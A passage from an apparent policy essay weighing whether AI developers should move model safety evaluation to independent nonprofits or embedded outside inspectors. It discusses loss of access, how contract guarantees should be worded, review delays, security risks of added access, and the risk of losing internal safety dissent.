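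Now suppose the parent withdraws access, saying that the nonprofit has mishandled confidential files. The nonprofit denies it and goes to court. During the nine-month case, the parent releases two new models that nobody outside the company has examined, and winning damages wouldn't make up for that. The team can still study public models, but it now publishes 10 findings a year, compared with 18 before it left, and the parent has no other safety team to fill the gap. On these figures, the public learns more from the spin-off only if the nonprofit has access at least 57% of the time, and the engineers act on fewer findings even if it always has access.

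A parent could also keep its promise in form only, by providing models late, offering too little computing power, or arguing that a new kind of system isn't a "model" under the contract. A better guarantee would define the systems it covers by what they do, so that it includes future ones, and would let the nonprofit announce every refused request, as Transluce can. The guarantee would be stronger still if a law barred the developer from releasing a model that the nonprofit hadn't been able to examine, because the developer would then lose more than the nonprofit by cutting off access.

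### Objections to separation

The loss of access is a serious objection to a full spin-off, because much of what matters happens during training. It is a weaker objection to embedding. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before deployment, and the 2026 agreements extend access to training records and unreleased models.

Slower adoption is harder to fix, because an outside report might take a month of review to reach the engineers. Goodfire's agreement avoids this delay by delivering its results mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but that also makes Goodfire look like a contractor. A developer could keep its own safety engineers and helpers like Goodfire alongside inspectors, provided it didn't present the helpers as independent.

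Separation also creates security risks. Every extra person with access to an unreleased model is someone a thief could bribe or deceive, and a spun-off laboratory with its own servers would be a second place to break into. To limit these risks, OpenAI has evaluators work on site with its equipment, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This protects the model but gives the company control over the evaluators' workplace and equipment. The security objection is therefore much stronger against a spin-off with copies of the models than against a few visitors using company laptops.

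The most worrying objection to separating the roles is that it might leave a developer with nobody inside who disagrees. If all its safety researchers left for a nonprofit, their former colleagues could come to see safety as something outsiders handle. Outside inspectors would then face a company whose staff cared less about safety and were better at passing inspections.

A developer can reduce this danger by moving only the people who judge whether a model is safe enough out of the company, and keeping those who work on making it safer. Britain did something similar when it moved the planning of the gas network to a public body and left daily operation with the pipeline owner. The division would be less clear-cut in AI, because the researcher who best understands a model's faults is often the one trying to fix them. Some researchers would therefore have to choose between fixing the model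 and judging whether it is safe enough.
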